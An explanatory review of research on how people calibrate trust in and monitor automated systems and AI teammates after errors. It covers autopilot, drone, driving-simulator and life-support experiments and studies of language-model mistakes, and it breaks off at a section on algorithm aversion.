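# How people monitor AI teammates after errors, and what the watching costs

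## What is calibrated trust, and what does it mean to monitor an AI teammate?

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system doing interdependent parts of a shared job. The people need to monitor the AI because it sometimes makes mistakes, but they cannot watch it all the time because they have their own work to do. Psychologists and engineers were studying how people divide their attention this way decades before present AI, with autopilots, control rooms and alarms, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research. An experiment with simulated drones illustrates nearly all of these terms.

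Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had 39 student pilots fly a drone to a series of target sites and report what they found there, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. On the way, each pilot searched a camera image for small camouflaged targets. A separate set of gauges showed the health of the aircraft's systems, and ten times during the experiment a gauge went out of its safe range. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that tracked the gauges and sounded an alert when it registered a failure. The fourth had no aid.

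The pilots' own task was flying and searching. A person's own task is the work they must do while the machine does its part. Many papers call it the concurrent or secondary task.

The aid could miss a problem, giving no alert for a bad gauge reading, or give a false alarm, reporting a problem that was not there. Designers balance these errors when they set an alarm's threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the alarm sound on slighter evidence, which gives fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Wickens and colleagues built aids with each kind of bias. One group's aid missed three of the ten failures and gave one false alarm, while another group's aid missed one failure and gave three false alarms. The remaining aid made no errors. The pilots knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made more often, but they did not know its exact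 error rate.

Two further terms, both from work Joachim Meyer published in 2001, describe what a person does with such an aid. Reliance means leaving the aid unwatched while it reports no problem, and compliance means acting on its alerts. In eye-tracking data, pilots with the perfect aid spent 5.7% of their looking time on the gauges, against 13.0% for pilots with no aid, so they were relying on it. Pilots whose aid was prone to misses spent 18.6%. During busy periods, pilots with the perfect aid took about 4.5 seconds to move their eyes after an alert, while those whose aid was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds, a sign of lower compliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found in a similar laboratory task that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance.

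Monitoring is looking at what the AI is doing, or at the data behind it, to notice errors. A pilot who glances at the gauges while the alarm is silent is monitoring. Verification is checking a particular output against independent information before accepting it. The drone pilots also verified alerts. Those with the aid prone to false alarms took about 19 seconds longer to respond to a failure than those with the perfect aid. A slower first look accounted for 11.5 of those seconds, and Wickens and colleagues attributed the other 7.5 to pilots studying the gauges to make sure the alert was true.

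The distinction matters in practice because verification starts from an output, so it cannot catch a miss, which produces none. A person who skips verification risks commission errors, which means following the system's wrong advice. Oversight includes monitoring, verification, and the power to correct or stop the AI.

With a chatbot, most checking is verification, which is harder for researchers to observe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise the answers of language models, points out that conversation records show what users type next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions. For example, the records don't show when someone looks up a claim elsewhere without mentioning it.

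### Teammate or tool

*Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines human-AI teaming as people and AI agents "working interdependently toward shared objectives", and adds that the term does not credit the AI with human-like agency. Suppose a programmer writes the payment page of an online shop while an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps of a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a code editor) reorganises the database behind it. Their work is interdependent because the page will break if the agent renames a field, and the agent's work will be useless if the programmer changes what the page needs. A calculator, by contrast, has no further part in the job once it has given an answer. Because the programmer and the agent work at the same time, any time the programmer spends reading the agent's changes is time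 not spent on the payment page.

Gonzalez and colleagues describe a spectrum of roles in which an AI's behaviour ranges from static to adaptive and its agency from reactive to autonomous. The drone alarm is close to the static, reactive end, where an AI is a tool. It is still a fair model of the monitoring problem, because the pilots had their own task and the flight depended on both their part and the alarm's. It is a poorer model of an agent's mistakes, because a gauge alarm can only miss a problem or give a false alarm, whereas an agent can also competently carry out the wrong task.

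Researchers disagree about how far to treat AI as a teammate. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 empirical studies published between 2015 and 2025 and argues that people should view AI as a genuine teammate rather than a tool. Gonzalez and colleagues want AI to remain an adviser with little agency in safety-critical decisions, because people cannot hand over their accountability for the result. For the study of monitoring, the label matters less than how the work is arranged. If a "teammate" produces one recommendation and then waits, the person checking it has much the same job as with any other tool.

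### Calibrated trust

The standard account of trust in machines is *Trust in Automation*, a review by Lee and See (2004). It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where the agent may be a person or a machine. Both the uncertainty and the vulnerability matter. The drone pilots would not have needed to trust the alarm if they could have seen every gauge at every moment, or if the gauge readings had been of no consequence.

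Lee and See describe calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They draw it as a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads to misuse, where people depend on the machine when it fails. Their examples are an Airbus A320 whose pilots left the autopilot in control as it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned and then ran aground. Below the diagonal is what they call distrust and many others call undertrust. It leads to disuse, where people reject help that would have served them. They cite paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

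A single overall level of trust is not enough, and Lee and See add two more properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the machine's capability. A pilot who feels about as confident in an aid that catches 60% of failures as in one that catches 95% has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine, or its capability at a particular moment. Suppose an alarm catches 95% of engine faults during level flight but 60% during a steep climb. A pilot who always expects it to catch about 90% may be nearly right on average, yet overtrusts it on every climb. So calibrated trust here means trust that matches how reliable the AI is in the situation at hand. This matters a good deal for language models, which may be dependable on one question and wrong on the next, with no change of tone.

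It is hard to measure whether someone's trust falls on the diagonal, where trust matches reliability. A questionnaire gives a trust score, say 5 out of 7, and a test of the machine gives an error rate, but there is no fixed rule for which score matches which error rate. Experiments can usually show whether trust moves in the right direction when reliability changes, and by how much.

### Trust is an attitude, monitoring is a behaviour

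Lee and See distinguish trust from behaviour. They draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this model, and other factors affect whether it leads someone to use the automation. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters. People who have little trust in the machine and are confident in their own skill tend to take manual control, while people unsure of their skill tend to rely on the automation.

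Later work suggests that the gap between trust and dependence is wide. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied the machine's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), points the same way. It gave 17 military aviators four simulated flying tasks to do at once, with optional automation for each. ("Reliance" in that study meant the share of time the automation was switched on, which is broader than the sense used here.) The aviators' answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used the automation, but their workload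 did predict whether they followed a prompt to switch it on. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, so the review deserves more weight.

People can rely on an AI even when they don't trust it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who compared AI answers with those of human experts said they had little trust in the AI, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but they still relied on it heavily. They did so partly because asking an expert involved social barriers that asking an AI did not.

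Trust is still relevant to monitoring. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* and found that people who rated an automated system's performance as more trustworthy looked at it less often. Trust in how the system worked, or in what it was for, showed no such relationship. A person's opinion of a machine's performance may therefore help predict how often they look at it, even if it does little to predict whether they switch it on.

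Behaviour can also be a misleading measure. A person who gives the same answer as the AI may have followed it or reached that answer alone, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that simple counts of agreement cannot distinguish the two.

### Where the problem comes from

The classic statement of the difficulty is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and gains the new task of monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

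People are poorly suited to that new task. Their attention to a display on which little happens fades within about half an hour, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge thought a more serious irony was that people must monitor a computer that was given the job because it decides faster than they can and takes more into account. No person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor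 has been given an impossible task." Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously and that, where a person must follow their decisions in detail, they should work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if that makes them less efficient.

The paper is an argument with no experiment, and it was written about computers that apply fully specified rules. Language models do not work like that, and some of their errors are easy for a person to spot. The objection about speed is even stronger now, because an AI agent can write code much faster than anyone can read it.

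Research on trust began with the question of why operators used some machines and refused others. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. As Lee and See recount, the engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed in 1975 that trust might govern how people deal with automation, as it does how they deal with each other. From the late 1980s, Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee tested the idea with simulated plants. Muir and Moray reported in 1996 that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it highly. Trust can therefore reinforce itself, because a person who looks less often sees fewer faults and may come to trust the machine more even while faults occur. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because an operator who never switches the machine on has little chance to learn that it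 has improved.

Too little monitoring lets errors through, as on the *Royal Majesty*. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. When people monitor too much, their other work suffers. Bainbridge cites a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which results were worse with a computer aid than without one, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. The drone pilots whose aid was prone to misses looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, but caught no more failures. In quiet periods they spotted 61% of the camouflaged targets, against 89% for the unaided pilots, although with groups this small the differences in target detection could be chance (p = .10).

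Those pilots were not obviously wrong about their aid, either. It missed three failures in ten, and the experimenters had told them to expect misses. But a pilot can know how often the alarm fails and still not know how often to check the gauges, when each look risks missing a target under the camera.

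## How do trust and monitoring change after the AI makes a mistake?

People mostly adjust how often they check a machine as they go, rather than calculating it. They trust the machine more after seeing it work well and less after seeing it work badly, and that trust affects how closely they watch it. How closely they watch determines which successes and errors they see next, and those change their trust again.

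For example, a programmer might find that the AI agent reorganising a database has renamed a field and broken her payment page, so she starts to read every change it makes. After forty good changes in a row, she goes back to reading only a few. She will then notice an error only if it is in a change she reads, or if something breaks.

### The evidence for the loop

Much of the early evidence comes from a simulated pasteurisation plant. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported four experiments in which operators chose between automatic and manual control. Faults lowered their trust, and the effect was spread over several trials. After a brief fault, trust fell and then recovered. When a fault persisted, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Trust, confidence in their own manual skill and individual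 leanings together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers. In the last experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

Later researchers cite a 1992 paper by Lee and Neville Moray for the finding that a single failure can reduce trust considerably. In the plant experiments that Muir and Moray reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was.

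Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, wrote part of the loop as equations. ("Reliance" there means choosing automatic over manual control.) In their model, an operator has a belief about what the machine can do, and each observation moves that belief part of the way towards the machine's actual capability. Trust then follows belief with a lag:

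new belief = old belief + b × (actual capability − old belief)

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief

Here b depends on how clearly the display conveys the machine's capability, and s is how quickly trust follows belief. The full model adds some random variation to trust. Suppose belief and trust both start at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, b is 0.5, s is 0.2, and the machine's capability falls to 0 for one step, then returns to 0.9. Belief drops to 0.45, then climbs to 0.68 and 0.79. Trust drops to 0.81, then to 0.78 even though the machine is working again, and only then begins to rise. This lag could explain why the effect of a fault spread over several trials in Lee's plant.

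Belief changes in this way only while the operator can see how the machine performs. Gao and Lee point out that an air traffic controller can see how well a radar is working even when ignoring it, but nobody can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter without using it. In their model, if an operator stops using the sorter, their belief about it drifts back towards their initial assumption, whether or not that was right, so early distrust can reinforce itself. An AI agent is like the sorter, because a programmer can judge it only by giving it work.

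The loop also requires the person to find out whether the machine was right. A failure of the drone alarm showed on a gauge, but a chatbot's user may never learn that an answer was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants took advice from language models over repeated turns. When they got no feedback, an assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time. An assistant that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time, but the two figures are hard to compare because a correct assistant presumably agrees with people more often, and when it agrees it has nothing to persuade them of. A helpful track record did increase trust, more so for language models than for human advisers.

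### Why one failure outweighs one success

Trust usually falls further after a failure than it rises after a success. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) studied a construction robot and found that average trust rose from 65.3 before people had worked with the robot to 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully. In a later task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 when the robot failed, then settled at 61.0. In *User Trust Dynamics*, Yu, Conway and colleagues tested systems with different levels of accuracy and also found that failures affected trust more than successes did. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) treats this "negativity bias" as one of three regular properties of trust in automation. The other two are that trust at one moment depends on trust the moment before, and that an average person's trust settles as they keep working with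 the same machine.

Some of this imbalance would appear even in someone with no special sensitivity to bad news. Gao and Lee's rule for belief can be applied to single jobs by scoring a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If someone expects the machine to succeed 95% of the time, a success is 0.05 better than expected and a failure is 0.95 worse, so a failure moves the belief 19 times as far. Bayesian updating has the same imbalance. If each outcome moves the belief a tenth of the way toward that outcome's score, one failure lowers it from 0.95 to 0.855, and it takes about ten successes in a row to recover. Slow recovery after an error therefore does not by itself show that someone is overreacting. By the same arithmetic, a success should count for more than a failure when people expect the machine to fail most of the time.

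Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, suggest another reason. Drivers have a mental model of a car's automation, meaning some idea of what it does and why. An unexpected failure contradicts this model immediately, but trust can recover only after the driver has seen the system work again and revised the model to account for the failure.

If they are right, people who understand a failure should lose less trust or regain it sooner. Some evidence supports this. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that malfunctions and requests to take over temporarily lowered drivers' trust in an automated car, but that clear information beforehand prevented the dip. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), after a robot broke people's trust, those who heard an explanation from it had nearly returned to their earlier trust ratings by the end, averaging 7.89, while those who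 heard none averaged 6.21.

Failures can also be easier to notice than successes. A swerve makes a driver look up from a video, but nothing does while the car keeps to its lane. A person who has stopped watching will therefore notice few of the successes and most of the dramatic failures. Less obvious failures, such as a wrong figure in a long report, may not affect trust, because nobody sees them.

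### Drivers after a swerve

Ebinger and colleagues measured drivers' trust and gaze as an automated car failed and recovered. They put 40 drivers in a simulator with conditional automation, which steers and controls the speed while the driver does something else. The driver must take over when alerted, and must also notice some faults that trigger no alert. The participants had held a licence for more than three years but had little or no experience of automated driving. The researchers told them they could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove but were still responsible for safety, and gave them no information about the system's limits. The video served as the drivers' own task, although watching it was optional.

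Each person made three drives of about 15 minutes along the same 33 km of motorway. Eight times in each drive, a researcher asked over an intercom how much they trusted the system at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. Eye-tracking glasses recorded how much of the time they looked at the video and how much at the driving. The simulator counted how often they switched the automation off. (Ebinger and colleagues use "reliance" for both leaving the automation on and watching it less.)

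In the third drive, the car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Trust fell after the first swerve. Ten seconds after the second swerve ended, trust was higher than at the previous rating, and it kept rising over the next two ratings and eventually recovered fully. Monitoring rose after the first swerve and then dropped again, without the gradual decline the researchers had predicted. They found no significant difference in how much drivers watched the road between the start and end of the drive.

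The evidence that trust recovers more slowly than gaze is weaker than it looks. Both results come from the half of the drivers whose car swerved early in the drive, 20 people for trust and 19 for gaze. The researchers averaged gaze over whole minutes that did not line up with each swerve. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data whether trust and monitoring recover differently.

For the other half of the drivers, the swerves came late in the drive. Earlier experiments with other machines had produced conflicting results on whether late failures damage trust more than early ones. Researchers who used a questionnaire at the end found that late failures did more damage, perhaps because they were fresh in people's minds. Researchers who added up changes in trust during the session found early failures worse. Ebinger and colleagues point out that this total includes the low ratings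 while people recover from an early failure, but misses most of those that would follow a late one because the session ends first.

The researchers compared drivers' trust ratings just before and just after the failure. Trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. With only 20 drivers in each group and widely varying responses, the data would also fit a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that understanding protects trust. The researchers had expected drivers with more experience of the system to understand it better and so lose less trust, but these drivers did not lose less.

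The first two drives tested the effect of risk. The low-risk drive was in sunshine with a highly reliable system. The high-risk drive had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told drivers that half their payment for the high-risk drive depended on performance, though they later paid everyone in full. Between the low-risk and high-risk drives, average trust fell from 5.72 to 3.77, the share of gaze on the video fell from 42% to 27%, and the average number of manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3.

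People watched more when an error would have had worse consequences, which is how they avoid complacency. But the slight drifts were also small errors, so the experiment cannot separate the drivers' response to danger from their response to a car that was driving worse. Everyone did the low-risk drive first, but this probably did not create the result, because trust tends to grow with use and the order should have raised trust in the second drive.

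### Operators after a wrong diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied how people verify an automated aid's advice. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on and the aid proposed a diagnosis. If the student confirmed it, the aid carried out the repair. To verify the diagnosis first, the student could click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph to see its reading for ten seconds. For most faults, this took two to four readings. Meanwhile, the students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

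For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault, then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a final wrong one. The other half saw the same sequence without the early error.

The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end. To hide the question's purpose, the researchers made it one of 18 about different parts of the system. In the long sessions, students who saw no early failure trusted the aid more and more over the first three blocks. When it failed at the end, their trust fell slightly below its starting level. Students who saw an early failure lost trust sharply and were still wary after five correct diagnoses. Their trust then recovered slowly but never reached the other group's level. The final failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

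Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one early failure. The figure is rough because the last rating before the second failure came after about 15 correct diagnoses.

The researchers measured checking by using click records to calculate the share of necessary readings each student opened before confirming a correct diagnosis. Students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4%, and the others opened 92.0%. The difference lasted the whole two hours, even as trust recovered. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to confirm or reject a diagnosis, so the extra checking added little time.

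When the aid gave its wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure (4.5%) followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 without one (20.4%). These commission errors are the most direct evidence that seeing a machine fail can protect people from its next mistake, but most of the difference comes from the short sessions. After 5 correct diagnoses, none of the 22 students with an early failure followed the wrong advice, while 6 of the 22 others did. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were 2 and 3. The protection may therefore have faded in the longer sessions, even though the extra checking continued. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of session length, but with so few errors they could easily have missed one.

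### How much a glance reveals

Both experiments used behaviour to infer whether a person is alert to the possibility that the machine is wrong, which nobody can observe directly. The car study used gaze, which researchers can record continuously without interrupting anyone, but its link to trust is loose. Sato and colleagues reported a link, but Ebinger and colleagues note that several studies of automated driving found a correlation between trust and monitoring, while others found none.

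One reason is that people look at things for many purposes. Heavy rain makes the road harder to see, so a driver may look at it for longer whatever they think of the automation. A driver watching a video also looks at the road more when the video is dull than when it is gripping. People can also look at information without noticing what it means. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment, 5 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

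People can also shift their attention without moving their eyes. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, looked for a sign of distrust in these shifts. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a careful stance that helps people catch an AI's errors without rejecting all its output. They expected people to pay more attention to a wrong output than to a correct one.

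In their method, two shapes flicker a fraction of a second apart, and the participant says which flickered first. People tend to notice a flicker sooner on the shape they are attending to more, so their answers over many trials show how they divide their attention. In the main experiment, 49 students (after exclusions) first learned to sort the shapes into two types. They then saw two shapes with a single label, and the researchers asked them to imagine that the label came from an AI. In some trials the label was right for one shape and wrong for the other.

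The wrongly labelled shape got 50% of the students' attention, the share expected by chance. How hard a shape was to sort did affect attention. In an earlier experiment without labels, the harder of two shapes got only 45%, although the researchers had expected it to get more. When at least one label was wrong, the students processed the shapes slightly more slowly overall, but the evidence was weak, and the slowdown was unrelated to how well they judged the labels (r = 0.04).

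The students knew that no AI was involved and had only three seconds for each judgement, which may have pushed their attention towards the easy shapes. A radiologist who sees a suspicious diagnosis might well study the scan more closely. But the experiments give reason not to treat attention to an output as a sign that someone doubts it. They also suggest that people may give the least attention to the cases that are hardest to judge, which may be where they most need to check the AI.

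### Why checking lasted in one experiment and not the other

The car and control-room results seem to conflict. Drivers in the car experiment soon went back to the video while their trust was still recovering, but students in the control-room experiment kept checking often even as their trust recovered. Neither experiment varied the conditions that might explain the difference, though some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

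A plausible explanation is that people check less when checking demands more of them. A student could open one more reading with a click, but a driver who watched the road had to miss part of the video. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, with 56 other students and the same simulator, supports this explanation. Students verified simple and moderately complex faults almost completely, but did less for the most complex faults, where they also had to change the system's settings and watch what happened. The drop was clearest among students whose aid carried out the whole repair for them.

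The other activity may also have mattered. A video has a story to follow, whereas recording a number every minute gives people no reason to hurry back to the task. Drivers also had to pause the video by hand to deal with a swerve without missing anything. Ebinger and colleagues noticed that this complicated drivers' reactions, but did not measure the effect. Drivers give up more with each look at the road when the other activity is attractive, so these experiments cannot separate the activity's appeal from the burden of checking.

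Training differed even more. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, is the first report of the life-support experiment. Students practised for about four hours, much of that time diagnosing faults without the aid, and had to pass a test on another day. The researchers then told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to cross-check its diagnoses. This may be why even students who had seen no failure opened 92% of the necessary readings. Their trust rose over three blocks, but their checking did not fall significantly. They seem to have been following the rule to cross-check, which the drivers did not have, more than their own level of trust. An early failure would have shown them why the rule was there.

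The two machines also differed in how easily people could tell they were working again. A driver could see at a glance that the car was back in its lane, but a student could check a diagnosis only by opening the readings, or by confirming it and waiting to see whether the alarm cleared. Drivers therefore had good evidence that it was safe to look away, while students had to keep checking to get such evidence.

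The conflict may also be smaller than it seems. The lasting effect in the control room was a difference of about five percentage points between two groups. The car study compared the same 19 drivers at different times, and the share of time they spent looking at the road varied a great deal, so a lasting change of five points would probably have gone unnoticed. The control-room study averaged checking over half-hour blocks, which could hide a brief surge just after a failure.

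Of these explanations, the effort of checking and the training people received have the most support. Most people who use a language model at work have not spent four hours learning to do its job by hand, and many have not been told to verify every answer. Checking an answer may mean finding a source or running some code, which takes much longer than a click. So after an error, their extra checking is likely to fade, as the drivers' did. It should last longer where an employer requires verification and the software shows the evidence next to the answer. But these predictions come from simulator studies in which people used the automation for at most a couple of hours, while people work with the same AI for months.

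The errors also differ in how much they reveal about later ones. When the life-support aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the students learned little about which diagnosis would be wrong next. A language model's mistakes can be more informative. If it gets a question about tax law wrong, the person has more reason to check its next answer about tax than its next translation. Neither experiment could show whether people make that distinction or become warier of everything the machine does.

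## Which mistakes make people most wary?

People can react only to the mistakes they notice, and they overlook many. Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Just 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm, probably because a false alarm gives people something to look at and question and a miss does not.

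Trust fell among participants who noticed the failures and rose among those who did not, to whom the 40-minute session seemed flawless. The researchers could not choose who would notice, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Eye-tracking showed, for example, that people who noticed the failures looked at the central feed more often and for longer.

Most experiments that compare kinds of error avoid this problem by making the errors obvious or telling participants about them. Because participants know about the errors, the results probably overstate how wary people become in ordinary work.

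### Confidently wrong answers

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to test how people respond to confident errors. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions had fictional premises, such as the discovery of a painting in a hidden vault, so nobody could know the answer or look it up. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth.

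The AI was a simple simulation that was normally right 70% of the time. Its confidence was normally a useful guide, ranging from 45% to 85% when it was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. After ten normal questions, one group saw the AI get five in a row wrong with 70% to 100% confidence, followed by 45 more normal questions. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for a group that saw only normal questions, and was still betting less in the last 20 questions. It also judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the other group.

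A third group saw five right answers with confidence of only 10% to 40%. Their bets fell too, but by less. On later questions, they earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 for the group that saw confident errors and 5.2 for the group that saw neither. Either kind of mismatch seems to have made people worse at using the confidence figure, even after it was reliable again.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors. A single one lowered bets by about half a cent, which could be chance (p = 0.24). Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, but seven or nine did not lower them further.

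The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of how confident the AI was when wrong from the effect of how often it was wrong. Five normal questions would include only one or two wrong answers, and no group saw five low-confidence wrong answers in a row. The bets also measure trust only indirectly. Participants could bet that the AI was wrong, so a low bet showed that they doubted their own ability to tell whether it was right, which is not quite the same as distrusting the AI.

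Language models usually don't give a percentage, but people still distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants said they would be more willing to use a chatbot again after a factual error than after a biased answer or a hallucination (made-up information). These intentions depend on the person knowing that the answer was wrong.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

In two experiments from 2006, people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. When the aid made errors on easy targets, participants trusted it less on difficult ones too and disagreed with it more. They did worse overall than people whose aid failed only on difficult targets. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

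Failure at an easy task predicts failure at a hard one less reliably for an AI than for a person. An AI may write a working program and then miscount the letters in a word. Researchers call this uneven ability a jagged frontier.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's willingness to use an AI tool depends on how difficult the tasks it fails are. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules gave them reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

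More errors led to lower bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid 23 cents and those who had seen it fail on hard ones bid 25 cents, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.161).

Participants who saw the tool fail five times in ten bid only 6 cents less than those who saw it fail once. If they had expected it to succeed as often as in the demonstration, reasonable bids would have been 25 cents after five failures and 45 cents after one, a difference of 20 cents. Even those who had seen only one error bid low, which may be because participants had to write their own descriptions for the new diagrams.

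The results may conflict with the 2006 result because the earlier participants could look for the target themselves and overrule the aid if they doubted it, while the diagram participants could only pay for the tool or go without. Bids may also be an insensitive measure, because easy errors did slightly lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them (p = 0.036).

People's expectations of AI may also have changed. Anthis and colleagues found that easy errors lowered bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least after they had seen five errors. People who follow the subject may already expect AI to fail at simple things. The finding comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

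### Mistakes with a pattern

Suppose the programmer from the previous section learns that her AI agent often gets date formats wrong but almost never makes other errors. She can check the dates and leave the rest alone. If the same number of errors turned up at random, she would have to check everything or accept some risk everywhere. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between where an AI succeeds and fails its error boundary, and argues that a team does best when the person knows where that line is.

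If that is right, errors should make people wary of everything an AI does, unless a clear pattern limits their wariness to one kind of task. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on human-AI teams, notes that researchers have seldom compared different patterns of error. Anthis and colleagues have proposed a way to do so. In their experiment the pattern was easy to spot, because the diagrams ran in order of difficulty and the errors came at one end. They suggest tying the errors to something obscure, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or scattering them at random. They expect people to avoid a tool with hidden patterns more than one that fails on easy tasks, but they have not yet reported a result.

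### First impressions

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors at the start affect how people check later work. They had 2,784 people check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Everyone then checked the same seven figures, four of which were wrong.

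The first three figures made no meaningful difference to how people judged the other seven. Both groups were about equally accurate on those seven and flagged about the same number as wrong. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure independently.

Another possibility is that many participants did not realise the first three figures were wrong. The paper describes no feedback after each table, and some errors were hard to spot. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits, but only 31% of the errors they could not spot without understanding the reporting rules. The students in the life-support experiment, whose checking did change after an early error, had the training to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

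When people can see the error, its seriousness seems to matter more than whether it comes first. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine that they were military operators or social media moderators and showed each of them an AI classifying 14 images. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless as a threat. The researchers varied how serious the mistake was and when it came.

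Trust was 2.72 out of 5 after a serious mistake on the last image and 3.35 after a minor one. The differences between individual conditions were significant only in the military scenario. Some social media moderators who saw a mistake on the first image said they had warmed to the AI as it got the rest right. But participants rated their trust only once, straight after the last image, so the result may partly reflect how recent the mistake was.

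### Do people judge an AI more harshly than a person?

*Algorithm aversion*, a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, is the best-known evidence that people are more forgiving of a human's mistakes than a machine's. In its experiments, people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the human.

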